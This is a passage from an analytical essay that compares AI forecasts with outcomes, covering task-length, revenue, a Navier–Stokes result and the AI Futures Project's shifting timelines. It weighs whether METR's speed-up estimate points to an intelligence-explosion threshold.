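| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

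Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

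These errors aren't independent. Todd traces many of his own to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. A forecaster who expected it to slow down would have been wrong about several measures at once, so four misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Forecasters also didn't underestimate progress on every measure. Epoch AI scored a separate survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%, but the same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability.

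The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and it hardly changed in August.

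In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

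Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

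Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong, as they mostly interpret it, or that the estimate is too high. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace. At 1.3, AI's share would multiply the pace by only about 1.2. The forecast deserves attention, but it depends heavily on one uncertain number. The group's methods also give different dates, with central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

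No company will ever have to choose between AI researchers working without people and the best people working without AI, so someone will have to infer which it would prefer. No one is well placed to judge that, but it is still far easier to assess than whether the singularity has arrived.

### Whether fast progress shows that there is a threshold

Forecasters can greatly underestimate the speed of progress even when there is no threshold. Suppose they expect some ability to double every seven months and it actually doubles every four. After two years it will be 64 times its starting level, where they expected about 11 times, even though no single month stood out. Energy forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for years, and nobody can name a day when it became decisive.

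Accurate forecasts wouldn't rule out a threshold either. Engineers can often predict when a rising reservoir will overflow its dam, but the overflow is still a disaster. Todd's scores are therefore good evidence about how fast AI is improving but poor evidence about whether any moment in its improvement will be decisive. They still matter for preparation, because people who plan for something in 2054 have 28 fewer years to prepare if it happens in 2026.

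METR's estimate bears more directly on whether there is a threshold, because it concerns the cause of the speed-up. If AI is responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of AI research, then AI progress is speeding up further AI progress, as an intelligence explosion requires. This feedback would also have to be strong enough to continue as ideas get harder to find, and one estimate for one company can't show that.

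Even then, the change would be decisive only if people couldn't reverse it. Lifland and colleagues evidently think they still can, since they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If the singularity is a point of no return, as Musk says, their advice makes sense only if it hasn't happened yet.
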